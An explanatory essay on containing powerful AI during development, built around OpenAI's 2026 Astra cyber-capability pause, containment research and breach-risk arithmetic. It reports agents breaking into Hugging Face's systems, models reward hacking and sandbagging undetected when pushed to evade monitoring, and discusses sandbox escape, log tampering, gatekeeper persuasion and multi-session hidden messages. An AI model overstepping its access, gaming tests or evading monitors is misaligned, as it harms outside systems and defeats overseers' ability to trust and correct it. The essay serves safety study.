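# When an AI system is too dangerous for ordinary hardware: containment, and what developers should say about it

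## What does "too dangerous for ordinary hardware" mean?

Containment means the measures that limit what a running AI system can reach or affect. Developers have to run a model to train it and find out what it can do, and a model that can operate a computer may be able to interfere with other people's computers. For this reason, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a pause in part of its research on 7 August 2026. The pause, described in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), applied only to internal activities involving Astra, a model it had not yet released, that did not yet meet a stricter set of security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

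OpenAI had concluded from a few days' test results and from expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds, levels of ability fixed in advance at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Critical is the highest threshold and requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and build working attacks on them, without human help, "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made clear that the August assessment was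 preliminary. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September.

The stricter controls dealt with isolation, access to networks and tools, protection of the model itself, and monitoring; none concerned chips. "Ordinary hardware" is shorthand for an ordinary environment, meaning the shared, networked computers on which a developer normally trains and tests models, without special isolation. A model on such a machine has very few ways to act if it can only return text to a researcher, but if it also has a command line, a stored password and a path to the internet, it can do anything its skill allows.

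OpenAI decided which runs to pause based on what they were permitted to do. In July 2026, its agents (models that use tools to carry out many steps on their own) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused runs in its research clusters that involved frontier models and could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

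The physical machine does matter in one respect. A sandbox is a computing environment that isolates a model's code from the host machine and other systems, but the sandbox still runs on that host. A model that escapes it ends up on the host, alongside whatever else is there.

A model is too dangerous for ordinary hardware when its developer can no longer rely on the controls around its usual machines to keep it from reaching and harming something outside. This can happen because the model has improved, or suddenly, without any change in the model, because someone has opened a new connection.

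### Training a model, using it and releasing it

Public discussion often fails to distinguish three decisions: where a developer may train and test a model, whether its staff may use it, and whether outsiders may have it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats these as successive stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

During training and testing, OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring because it does not yet know how well aligned the model is, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend and accepts their oversight. Staff use is called internal deployment, which means a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the model ever goes on sale. Internal deployment can expose the model to far more than training does, even though the model stays inside the company. Employees can let it reach the wider internet, the messaging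 service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same OpenAI post.

OpenAI's rules also apply to different decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High threshold, one level below Critical, needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security controls during development. For cybersecurity, a High model also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. At Critical, the company must have safeguards during development whatever its release plans, and the 2025 text required it to halt development until it had specified what would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best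 practice for frontier AI development* (2026) has since observed that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

Whether a model is safe to release and whether an experiment is safe to run are separate decisions. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release but said it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. A finished model is released with refusals, filters and monitoring around it, while an experimental run may have a less settled model and an environment that nobody has yet brought up to standard. A model that a developer would never release to the public may also be reasonable to study in a sealed environment.

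A developer therefore needs a separate argument for each decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally that documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. An argument that a model is safe to train in a sealed cluster is no reason to think it safe on an employee's laptop.

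A developer can release a model by letting outsiders use it on the developer's servers or by giving them its weights, the numbers that make up the model. If the developer keeps the weights, it can monitor how people use the model, restrict it and withdraw it. A forum post on the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues for relative calm because small-scale misuse will probably happen, and be noticed, before large-scale misuse does. That argument is reasonable for crimes that grow gradually, but weaker for the harms the framework was written around, because OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other criteria, its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

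Once the weights are on other people's machines, the developer can no longer contain the model. Every containment measure is a setting on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can change the setting. The new holder can remove the network limits, delete the monitor and make copies, and the developer cannot shut the model down.

The only safeguards that travel with a model's weights are those built in by training, and whoever holds the weights can train the model further. The AISI tested one such safeguard, the removal of hazardous material from training data, in protein models with public weights. It found the method effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training of this kind. This is only modest evidence about hacking agents, which are very different from protein models. OpenAI's framework addresses the same risk, stating that testers should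 consider what fine-tuning could bring out when the company intends to release weights. Theft has the same effect as release, because the thief can also fine-tune the model.

### People who misuse the model, and the model itself

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names two pathways to severe cyber harm. Malicious people may use the model to attack others, or the model may take unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same division in the company's safety work. Someone who steals the model's weights falls under the first pathway, but does not have to get past the safeguards on the developer's own service.

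Misuse and containment failures need different defences. If a criminal asks for help with a break-in, the model can refuse, or the company can close the account. Neither helps when a researcher sets a legitimate task and the model oversteps its permissions to complete it. A sandbox, in turn, doesn't stop a paying customer from misusing the model. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system's defences to find and repair weaknesses, also differs between the two. Testers check for misuse by trying to get a model past its refusals, while OpenAI tests containment by having its strongest models try to escape its research systems.

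Before release, more of the risk comes from the model itself. The company has few users to worry about, so the human threats are mainly insiders and thieves, while the model is already running code. OpenAI states that the danger of unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as to release.

The framework offers several claims a developer could use to argue that such a model will not cause severe harm by itself: the model cannot carry out the necessary tasks alone, it has sound values, it follows instructions reliably, overseers will catch it in time, or it lacks any channel through which to do the damage. Containment supports the last claim. A developer cannot make the first claim about a model at the Critical cyber threshold, because that threshold describes attacks without human intervention. The developer must then rely more on the other claims, which cyber skill can also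 weaken. According to the framework, a model that could get round sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

A model can cause this kind of trouble just by trying to finish its task, without malice or a wish to escape, and the way developers train and test models gives it many chances to do so.

### What happens in a run

A training or evaluation run has a model, a task, a set of actions the model may take, an environment in which those actions have effects, and a grader that scores the outcome. Barber and Denain describe these parts in an account for the research organisation Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people in the industry.

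A small program called a harness gives the model its task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a browser. The model then writes text, which usually includes a chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. If the text contains a command, the harness runs it inside the sandbox and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop repeats until the model finishes or runs out of time. The grader then assigns a score, perhaps by running software tests on the model's work or by having another model judge it.

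According to NVIDIA's developer documentation, the same grader can serve both evaluation and training. In an evaluation, its scores become a benchmark result and the model doesn't change. In training, the scores become the reward, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) shows how large an evaluation of hacking ability can be. It has 898 tasks drawn from real software flaws. In each, the model receives a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to use them to gain unauthorised control of a target computer. The model proves success by retrieving a secret string that only a successful attack could reach. Because it might reach the string by an easier route, a second AI system reviews the whole attempt to check that it used the intended flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded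 on 120 tasks and averaged about 375 model calls per task, or some 337,000 calls for one pass through the benchmark.

This kind of test is awkward because the model is supposed to break through the barrier around the target but leave the one around the sandbox alone, and much the same skill would work on both.

Training involves so many attempts that behaviour too rare for a researcher to see by hand becomes close to certain across a run. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 tries, because a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt earns the same score. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a run has 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts each, and that the model tries to escape the sandbox in one attempt in 10,000. It would be expected to try six or seven times, and the chance of at least one try is above 99 per cent if the attempts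 are independent.

Scoring a model also pushes it toward shortcuts. Reward hacking is earning the reward for a task without doing it as intended, for example by looking up the solution to a programming problem instead of solving it. NIST, the US standards agency, treats cheating on evaluations as the same kind of behavior. A shortcut makes an evaluation's result unreliable, and if the grader misses one during training, the developer ends up rewarding the model for it.

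A sandbox is also rarely used alone. Before the July incident, OpenAI gave each run its own container, a lightweight sandbox, and controlled that container's network boundary separately, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Some runs were meant to have no internet or tools, while others needed a browser or extra software packages. Containers got packages from an internal store instead of the public internet. Such a store is a supporting service, which is software outside the sandbox that the sandboxed system is allowed to use.

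The arrangement is sensible, but it complicates the claim that a sandbox has "no internet access". Outbound access means any route by which a workload can send data out of its environment, directly or through another service. If the store can reach the internet and the model can make the store act on its behalf, the model has outbound access, regardless of its own container's settings.

### Why tests run with the safeguards off

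A model scores zero on a task whether it refuses or is unable to do it. To measure what a model can do, a developer has to tell these cases apart, so OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. Wang and colleagues also disabled safeguards for their main experiments.

As a general rule, OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. A determined attacker may find a way past refusals, so the test should approximate what that attacker could get from the model. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better way to draw it out.

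The drawback is that the version of the model with the fewest internal restraints is the one given attack tasks. Developers usually rely on defence in depth, which means several controls arranged so that the failure of one does not open the whole system, but a capability test begins with some of those controls missing. In the July evaluations, the models had none of the cyber safeguards, standing instructions or automatic review that OpenAI applies in its products. The company believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. That is its own assessment, but if it is right, the incident could happen only because the test left those safeguards out.

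Developers can keep some safeguards on during testing. Testers have to remove refusals because they change the score, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought and alerts a person doesn't affect the score unless someone intervenes. In its August announcement, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including training and evaluation. In a later test of whether Astra would cheat on ExploitGym's hardest tasks, the company left its safeguards running in "observation-only mode".

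## Why would a powerful system need to be contained while it is built?

A developer could avoid the risks of a capability test by not running it, but would then have to guess what its model can do. The argument for containing a system during development starts from that problem. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers have to run and test a system to learn whether it is safe.
2. A capable system can cause harm during the test.
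3. Before the test, developers do not know the system's aims, meaning the outcomes it will in fact pursue.
4. So they should test it in a place from which harm cannot spread.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that somebody will build the system, since there is nothing to contain if the developer abandons the project. The second is that such a place can exist at a price the developer will pay.

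The usual objections apply to different steps of the argument. Anyone who hopes to skip testing by proving mathematically that a system will behave well rejects premise 1. Anyone who says that staff can always switch the machine off rejects premise 2. Anyone who says that developers should focus on making systems well-behaved disputes premise 3, because a developer who already knew that the system's aims were good would hardly need a container. Other critics accept all three premises but reject the conclusion, either because they think a clever enough system will escape any container or because they think containers make their owners overconfident.

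Premise 2 was speculative when researchers first wrote about it, but it became much harder to dispute in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pointing to the off switch is a weak reply, because staff can't use it until they notice a problem.

### A container for testing

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) worked out the argument in detail in *The AGI Containment Problem*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person.

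One example is a program trained only to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. To such a program, bugs are as much a part of the game as running and jumping. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, so the score can be set to the largest number the game's memory can hold, about 2.1 billion. If the software around the game can record a larger number, the program can raise its score further by breaking into the computer that hosts the game, without any malice. It would then be running on a server, perhaps with a path to the internet.

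Babcock and colleagues infer that systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals under test. They would try to pass, even when the test is for a property they lack. They would also try to control the test environment, copy themselves to other computers and find the security flaws that make all this possible. The paper allows that some systems would do none of this, but the inference still gives a developer reason to expect trouble without knowing the system's aims. This makes testing circular because, in the paper's words, "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves."

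In 2016 this worry was theoretical, and it assumed a system that understands its own situation. Reward hacking is a more modest reason for the same worry, because it requires only a score and a way to raise it without doing the intended task.

Babcock and colleagues define containment as two tasks: preventing the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, and keeping developers' observations of it trustworthy. The second task is easy to overlook. If a system can edit its own test records, a sealed machine protects outsiders only during the test, and the developer may then release the system because of a false result.

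The paper lists six requirements for a container:

- Developers should know every channel through which the system can send or receive information. Blocking the internet is the obvious part, but the system should also be unable to signal through radio interference, read deleted files or store information for a later test.
- The system should have no control over logs or debugging information, so that a programmer who inspects it sees the computation it really performed.
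- Tripwires, which are automatic checks that halt the system when something looks wrong, should work reliably. The system should be unable to remove them or study them closely.
- Developers should be able to rerun a test on the same inputs and get the same result, so that they can investigate odd behaviour.
- After a test, they should be able to restore the hardware to a clean state. This rules out any access that would let the system rewrite firmware, the low-level software stored in a device.
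- Experiments that share hardware or run at the same time should be unable to communicate with one another.

Air-gapping, or physically disconnecting a computer from outside networks, helps mainly with the first of these and doesn't help with the logs or the test hardware. Developers also may not accept it. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of talk slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicted that developers would run all such experiments on networked computers so that they could get their work done, with restricted routers as the likely compromise. That prediction was fairly accurate for OpenAI's arrangement before July 2026.

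Babcock and colleagues acknowledged that no existing software met all six requirements. Operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) had a history of security flaws. Graphics processors, on which developers do most AI training, work poorly with virtual machines because they share memory with the host but lack some of the protections of ordinary processors. Even a debugger, which programmers use to inspect a running program, could contain flaws that let a hostile program escape or display false information.

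Since none of these tools was good enough alone, the paper recommended defence in depth combined with intrusion detection. A system would have to break an inner layer before it could attack the next one, and developers would ideally notice the first break and shut the system down. The paper expected this to go "a considerable way" towards solving the problem.

### What changed in 2017

A year later, the same researchers divided the problem into seven parts in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017): the threat, the trade-off between security and usability, the technical mechanisms, sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and what happens when one component fails.

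The guidelines describe containment as "not a long-term solution" but a tool for testing and developing systems that have better safety properties of their own. One such property is corrigibility, which means that a system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. Another comes from value learning, in which a system learns what people value and acts to further it. A system with both properties would not need a container, but according to the guidelines, developers are "very unlikely to get it right on the first try".

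The guidelines were more pessimistic about existing tools. Every major virtualisation and sandboxing product the researchers examined had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, and new flaws were appearing fast enough to suggest that many more remained. The researchers thought people could probably fix the flaws that are easy for humans to find, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to contain a system more intelligent than people.

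This would matter even for a model that is not more intelligent than people in general. Reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold would be enough, because a sandbox is also software with flaws.

The guidelines focused more on the people who would use a container. If it doesn't work with their usual software or takes too long to set up, researchers will eventually disable an important safeguard. They may also disable a tripwire that raises too many false alarms. The guidelines predicted that developers would run AGI on a cluster of connected computers, and said that sandboxing tools would need careful adaptation to work across one.

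The guidelines advised developers to keep sensitive information away from the system, including books on psychology and manuals for the software it runs on. That advice is harder to follow now than in 2017, when the researchers could cite game-playing programs that were given only a game's data. Developers now train language models on huge collections of public text, so a model has probably been trained on much of this material before anyone puts it in a sandbox. Developers can still withhold details of a particular container, such as its passwords and the placement of its tripwires.

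### Role-plays of an AI in a box

Long before these papers, people argued about whether a system could get out just by talking to its operator. In 2002 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to settle the question with a game. One person plays an AI confined to a text channel, and the other plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They talk for at least two hours. The AI's player may not offer any real-world payment, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out.

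Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, promising them $10 and $20 respectively if they did not release him. Babcock and colleagues report that he persuaded his gatekeepers to release him and that other players later repeated the result. He played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the next two, according to his own account quoted in *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article. Other players have also reported both outcomes. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, while *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss as the AI.

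The rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky's reason was that sceptics who read a transcript would say they would never have fallen for that argument. The wiki article objects that this secrecy is contrary to scientific method. The objection is strong, because without transcripts nobody can check whether the players kept to the rules, identify what persuaded the gatekeeper or work out a defence. Nobody can estimate a success rate either, because the players were self-selected and nobody has to report a game. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

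Some gatekeepers were sure that no conversation could make them open the box. If the reports are honest, they were wrong, even though the other player was only human. A few games are enough to refute a claim that strong, but they don't show that a language model could persuade trained staff.

The game also differs from a laboratory because its rules do not really let a gatekeeper think overnight and ask other people, which is how a commenter on the losing player's account said he would answer a real AI. This makes the game easier for the AI's player. But tricking the gatekeeper doesn't count, which makes the game harder, since a real system could benefit from an operator who opened a connection without understanding what the connection did. The 2017 guidelines note that nobody had yet studied ways of getting people to open a container by accident. The sensible precaution for a developer is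 to ensure that no single person can widen a system's access during a conversation with it.

### The output channel

The philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter form of isolation, in which developers would create AI systems inside a simulated world that no information could leave. He concluded that a "leakproof" world is impossible, or at least pointless. Developers have to observe the system to get any use from it, and whatever they observe has leaked out and can influence them. Information must not leak in either, because a system that knows about people can work out how to persuade them. Chalmers still thought an imperfect version was worth using on early systems.

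In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to make Chalmers' problem precise and proposed a protocol for confining AI systems more securely. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm while people gained some benefit from the system.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a less restrictive design, an "oracle" AI that can only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes even this design as not particularly safe. The system could still trap or manipulate people, or they could come to depend on it. An oracle is still safer than an AI that can act freely, and developers can add further precautions. The remaining danger comes from people who act on its answers, such as an engineer who follows its bad instructions while working on a machine the oracle cannot access.

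Measuring the output in bits makes the trade-off clearer. A single yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. The answers to *k* multiple-choice questions, each with *m* options, together carry at most *k* × log₂ *m* bits, so five questions with four options each carry at most 10 bits in total. That allows 1,024 possible sets of answers, few enough for the developer to list in advance and check one by one.

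Free text allows far more possible answers. If grammar and sense leave a writer only one bit of choice per character, which is a cautious assumption, a 1,000-character answer carries 1,000 bits. The system is then choosing among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. No one can check them all in advance, and some may be persuasive, misleading or harmful to the software that displays them.

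MIRI's slides make the same point about an output of only a few bits, which leaves no room to hide messages or tricks. But the number of bits measures only how much a system can communicate, not what happens when somebody relies on the answer. A wrong "yes" can be disastrous if the question was whether a chemical plant is safe to start. Small answers also add up, and 100 sessions of 10 bits each carry as much as the 1,000-character text. A system that can keep a plan going between sessions could deliver a long message in pieces.

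Limiting the output can also make the observations less trustworthy. If a developer ran ExploitGym and let out only a pass or a fail for each of its 898 tasks, the output would total 898 bits, but a pass wouldn't show whether the model used the intended flaw. To trust the result, the developer has to examine more output, which is then part of the channel too. The slides suggest that output is safer to read when the system controls it less directly or has optimised it for a known purpose other than persuasion, and that showing output to developers is much less risky than publishing it.

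In 2016 Babcock and colleagues classified containment by how much it hinders developers. Light containment is about as much trouble as adopting a new software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely limits what developers can do with the system. Restricting a system to a handful of multiple-choice answers is heavy containment. The 2017 guidelines reserved that label for measures that developers have strong theoretical reason to think no system can bypass, and classed firewalls and ordinary sandboxes as light. The guidelines also predicted that competing developers would reject heavy measures because adopting them would mean falling behind.

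Developers cannot use the strictest form of containment on an AI agent that is meant to write and run software, because its commands have to take effect somewhere. Modern isolation measures therefore mainly limit what those commands can reach.

### Many runs

Even a very small chance of a breach matters if the developer takes it often enough. Let *p* be the chance that a single run breaches the container. The chance that the run stays inside is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent runs all stay inside is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

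1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the result grows quickly:

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 500,000 | 99% |

These numbers are realistic. Training a model with 64 attempts at each task in a set the size of ExploitGym would involve more than 57,000 runs. To keep the overall risk across 50,000 runs below 1 per cent, the chance of a breach would have to be no more than about 1 in 5 million per run. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is only an illustration, and the true chance for a real container is usually unknown.

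The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of a breach and that the runs are independent, but real runs may not be. Suppose the only risk is a 1-in-100,000 chance that the container has a flaw so glaring that any run would get through it. Then either every run breaches the container or none does, and the overall risk stays at 1 in 100,000 however many runs there are. If each run's chance of a breach is *p*, the overall risk for *n* runs is at most *n* × *p*, however the runs are correlated. For the 50,000 runs, that limit is 50 per cent.

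It is more worrying if *p* itself rises. This can happen when a system can leave notes for later runs or exchange messages with others running beside it, because one run can then begin where another got stuck. The requirements for a clean reset and for isolation between tests help prevent this. A developer who has not met them has no good reason to calculate the combined risk as if each run started afresh.

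### Overconfidence, and the case for better-behaved systems

Someone could accept that developers need to test and that testing is dangerous, but still object that containment creates false confidence. A developer who trusts a container may do things inside it that would otherwise have seemed reckless. For example, suppose a new container cuts the chance of a breach per run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and the developer responds by increasing the number of runs from 50,000 to a million. The chance of at least one breach then rises from 39 to 63 per cent.

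A record with no breaches can also mislead. If each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a breach, a developer has about a 61 per cent chance of completing 50,000 runs without one, so that record would be weak evidence that the risk was any lower.

The objection is right about a real danger, but it is a poor reason to test without containment. A developer who needs the results would still run the tests, with less protection for everyone else. A better response is for the developer to approve the container only for a particular model, task and number of runs, and to reconsider when any of these changes.

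The other objection is that the effort would be better spent making the system well-behaved. This is an objection to the premise that developers don't know the system's aims, and over the long term it is largely right. Containment doesn't improve a system's aims, and it ends once others have the weights. This is why the 2017 guidelines treat containment as a means of developing systems that no longer need it.

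During development, though, the objection assumes what the tests are supposed to establish. Developers may have tried hard to make a system well-behaved, but they still have to find out whether they succeeded. Training also keeps changing the system, so an earlier good result may no longer apply. And a badly behaved system could pass its tests if it can tamper with them. Research on better behaviour therefore depends on trustworthy observations, which a container has to provide. Behaviour research and containment do compete for staff and money, and this argument doesn't determine how to divide those resources.

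The argument also does not show that containment will always be possible. The guidelines quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", and Yampolskiy (2022) later argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI. If they are right, a container can only give developers time to study a system while the barriers can still hold it.

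## When should a developer conclude that its usual environment is not enough?

A developer that waited for a breach would learn too late that its environment was inadequate, so the leading companies set capability thresholds in advance. For each threshold, the developer identifies a harm it fears, an ability a model would need to cause that harm, and the safeguards it promises for any model with that ability. Making the promise early helps because whoever reads the test results later may have a nearly finished model and a launch date, and may be tempted to decide that the ability is less alarming than it once seemed.

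OpenAI's capability thresholds are descriptions in words, and people inside the company judge whether a model fits them. Under its framework, the process begins with automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand that suggests a model may have crossed the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or an outside evaluation. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

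### High and Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help. The second is that it can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A hardened system is one set up to resist attack. The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so people could disagree about borderline models.

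| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Meets the zero-day condition or the novel-attack condition |
| During development | Security controls | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
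| Before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour | The development safeguards already apply |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards suited to the greater ability |

A High model makes familiar attacks easier and more frequent, while a Critical model could enable severe harm through means that have no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

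The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague", because "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be enough at any level of danger. The same objection applies to the Critical standard, which uses the same phrase. The halt is more definite, but it lasts only until the company has specified a standard, and writing a standard is easier than meeting it. In 2025, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it began to suspect Astra, it was still promising the revision.

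### The evidence on Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had rated all its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It tightened its controls without waiting for a firm finding, which came 25 days later, on 1 September. Acting early was consistent with the framework, under which work on safeguards starts once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

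OpenAI based it partly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent. But a model may have seen descriptions of those flaws in its training data, a problem called contamination, and could then succeed partly from memory. The test also provides little direct evidence about zero-days, because it uses flaws that people have already found.

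OpenAI therefore built an internal set of 20 more recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days outside the set. These results came from a version of Astra with the access OpenAI gives to approved security defenders, so they don't describe the ordinary product.

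The expert-led assessments matched the threshold's wording most closely. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser, broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control on a hardened operating system. OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the zero-day condition, although that condition refers to "many" critical systems, and one browser and one operating system are a small sample.

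Irregular, an outside firm, also tested the model with OpenAI, using three of its own test suites (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). In the largest, FrontierCyber, the model gets a goal to achieve against current software or hardware that has no planted flaw. CyScenarioBench tests whether the model can carry out a long attack from start to finish. The table combines Irregular's figures with scores from OpenAI's launch materials, as relayed by the security company Penligent.

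| Test | Reported by | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | 100% | 78.5% |
| 20 recent V8 flaws | OpenAI | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | 86 of 226 (38%) | 34 of 226 (15%) |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | Irregular | 59% | 27% |

Both models did much worse on the recent flaws than on ExploitBench. Either contamination or a harder set of flaws would explain the drop, and the scores alone don't show which is responsible. The gap between the models is better evidence, because they faced the same 20 flaws and Astra succeeded more than three times as often.

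Irregular's results support OpenAI's claim of a large increase in ability. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system and one on an up-to-date mobile device. But neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both of OpenAI's conditions require success against hardened targets, so these failures are a reason to doubt the Critical finding.

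The two accounts may still be compatible, because Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". Irregular's difficulty groups are also based on predictions, which were imperfect, since Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges but only 30 per cent of the Medium ones. The outside evidence confirms that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in real systems, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's own assessments for the stronger claim about hardened systems.

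### Rules at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that the company reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached a relevant level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it also reviews one before large internal deployments. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to identify less extreme risks sooner.

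These reviews come later than the safeguards OpenAI requires at Critical, because much of a model's training is already done by the time of a launch or a large internal deployment. DeepMind applies some safety and security measures during normal development, before a model reaches a threshold. But Flynn and colleagues don't name a level of hacking ability at which a training run has to stop or move to a more secure environment.

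Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, once had a rule of that kind. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026 when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reason given in the policy, as quoted by Axios, is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic held in mid-August that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, and that its commitment to safe scaling had not changed.

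The argument about competitors has some force against a long halt to all development, since a careful company could lose its influence over the field to careless ones. It is a much weaker argument against moving a dangerous run into isolation, because a rival's recklessness doesn't make Anthropic's own environment safer. It would also let every company continue because the others are continuing, so none would ever have to stop.

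OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The company must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, agrees that one company's restraint is too little but draws the opposite conclusion. Responding to OpenAI's slowdown, he told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*) that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He wants governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. She argued that developers should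 give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, without deciding in advance how long to delay.

### Acting on a suspicion

OpenAI's decision of 7 August suggests that a developer should act when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability. Taken literally, this rule is too strict to be useful, because a developer would have to put almost every model in its most secure environment. No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, and OpenAI regards its test results as a lower bound. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

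A better version takes into account how likely the danger is and how much is at stake. Let *q* be the chance that the model meets the threshold, *L* the expected loss that containment would avoid if it does, and *C* the cost of containment. Containment is worth its cost when

*q* × *L* > *C*.

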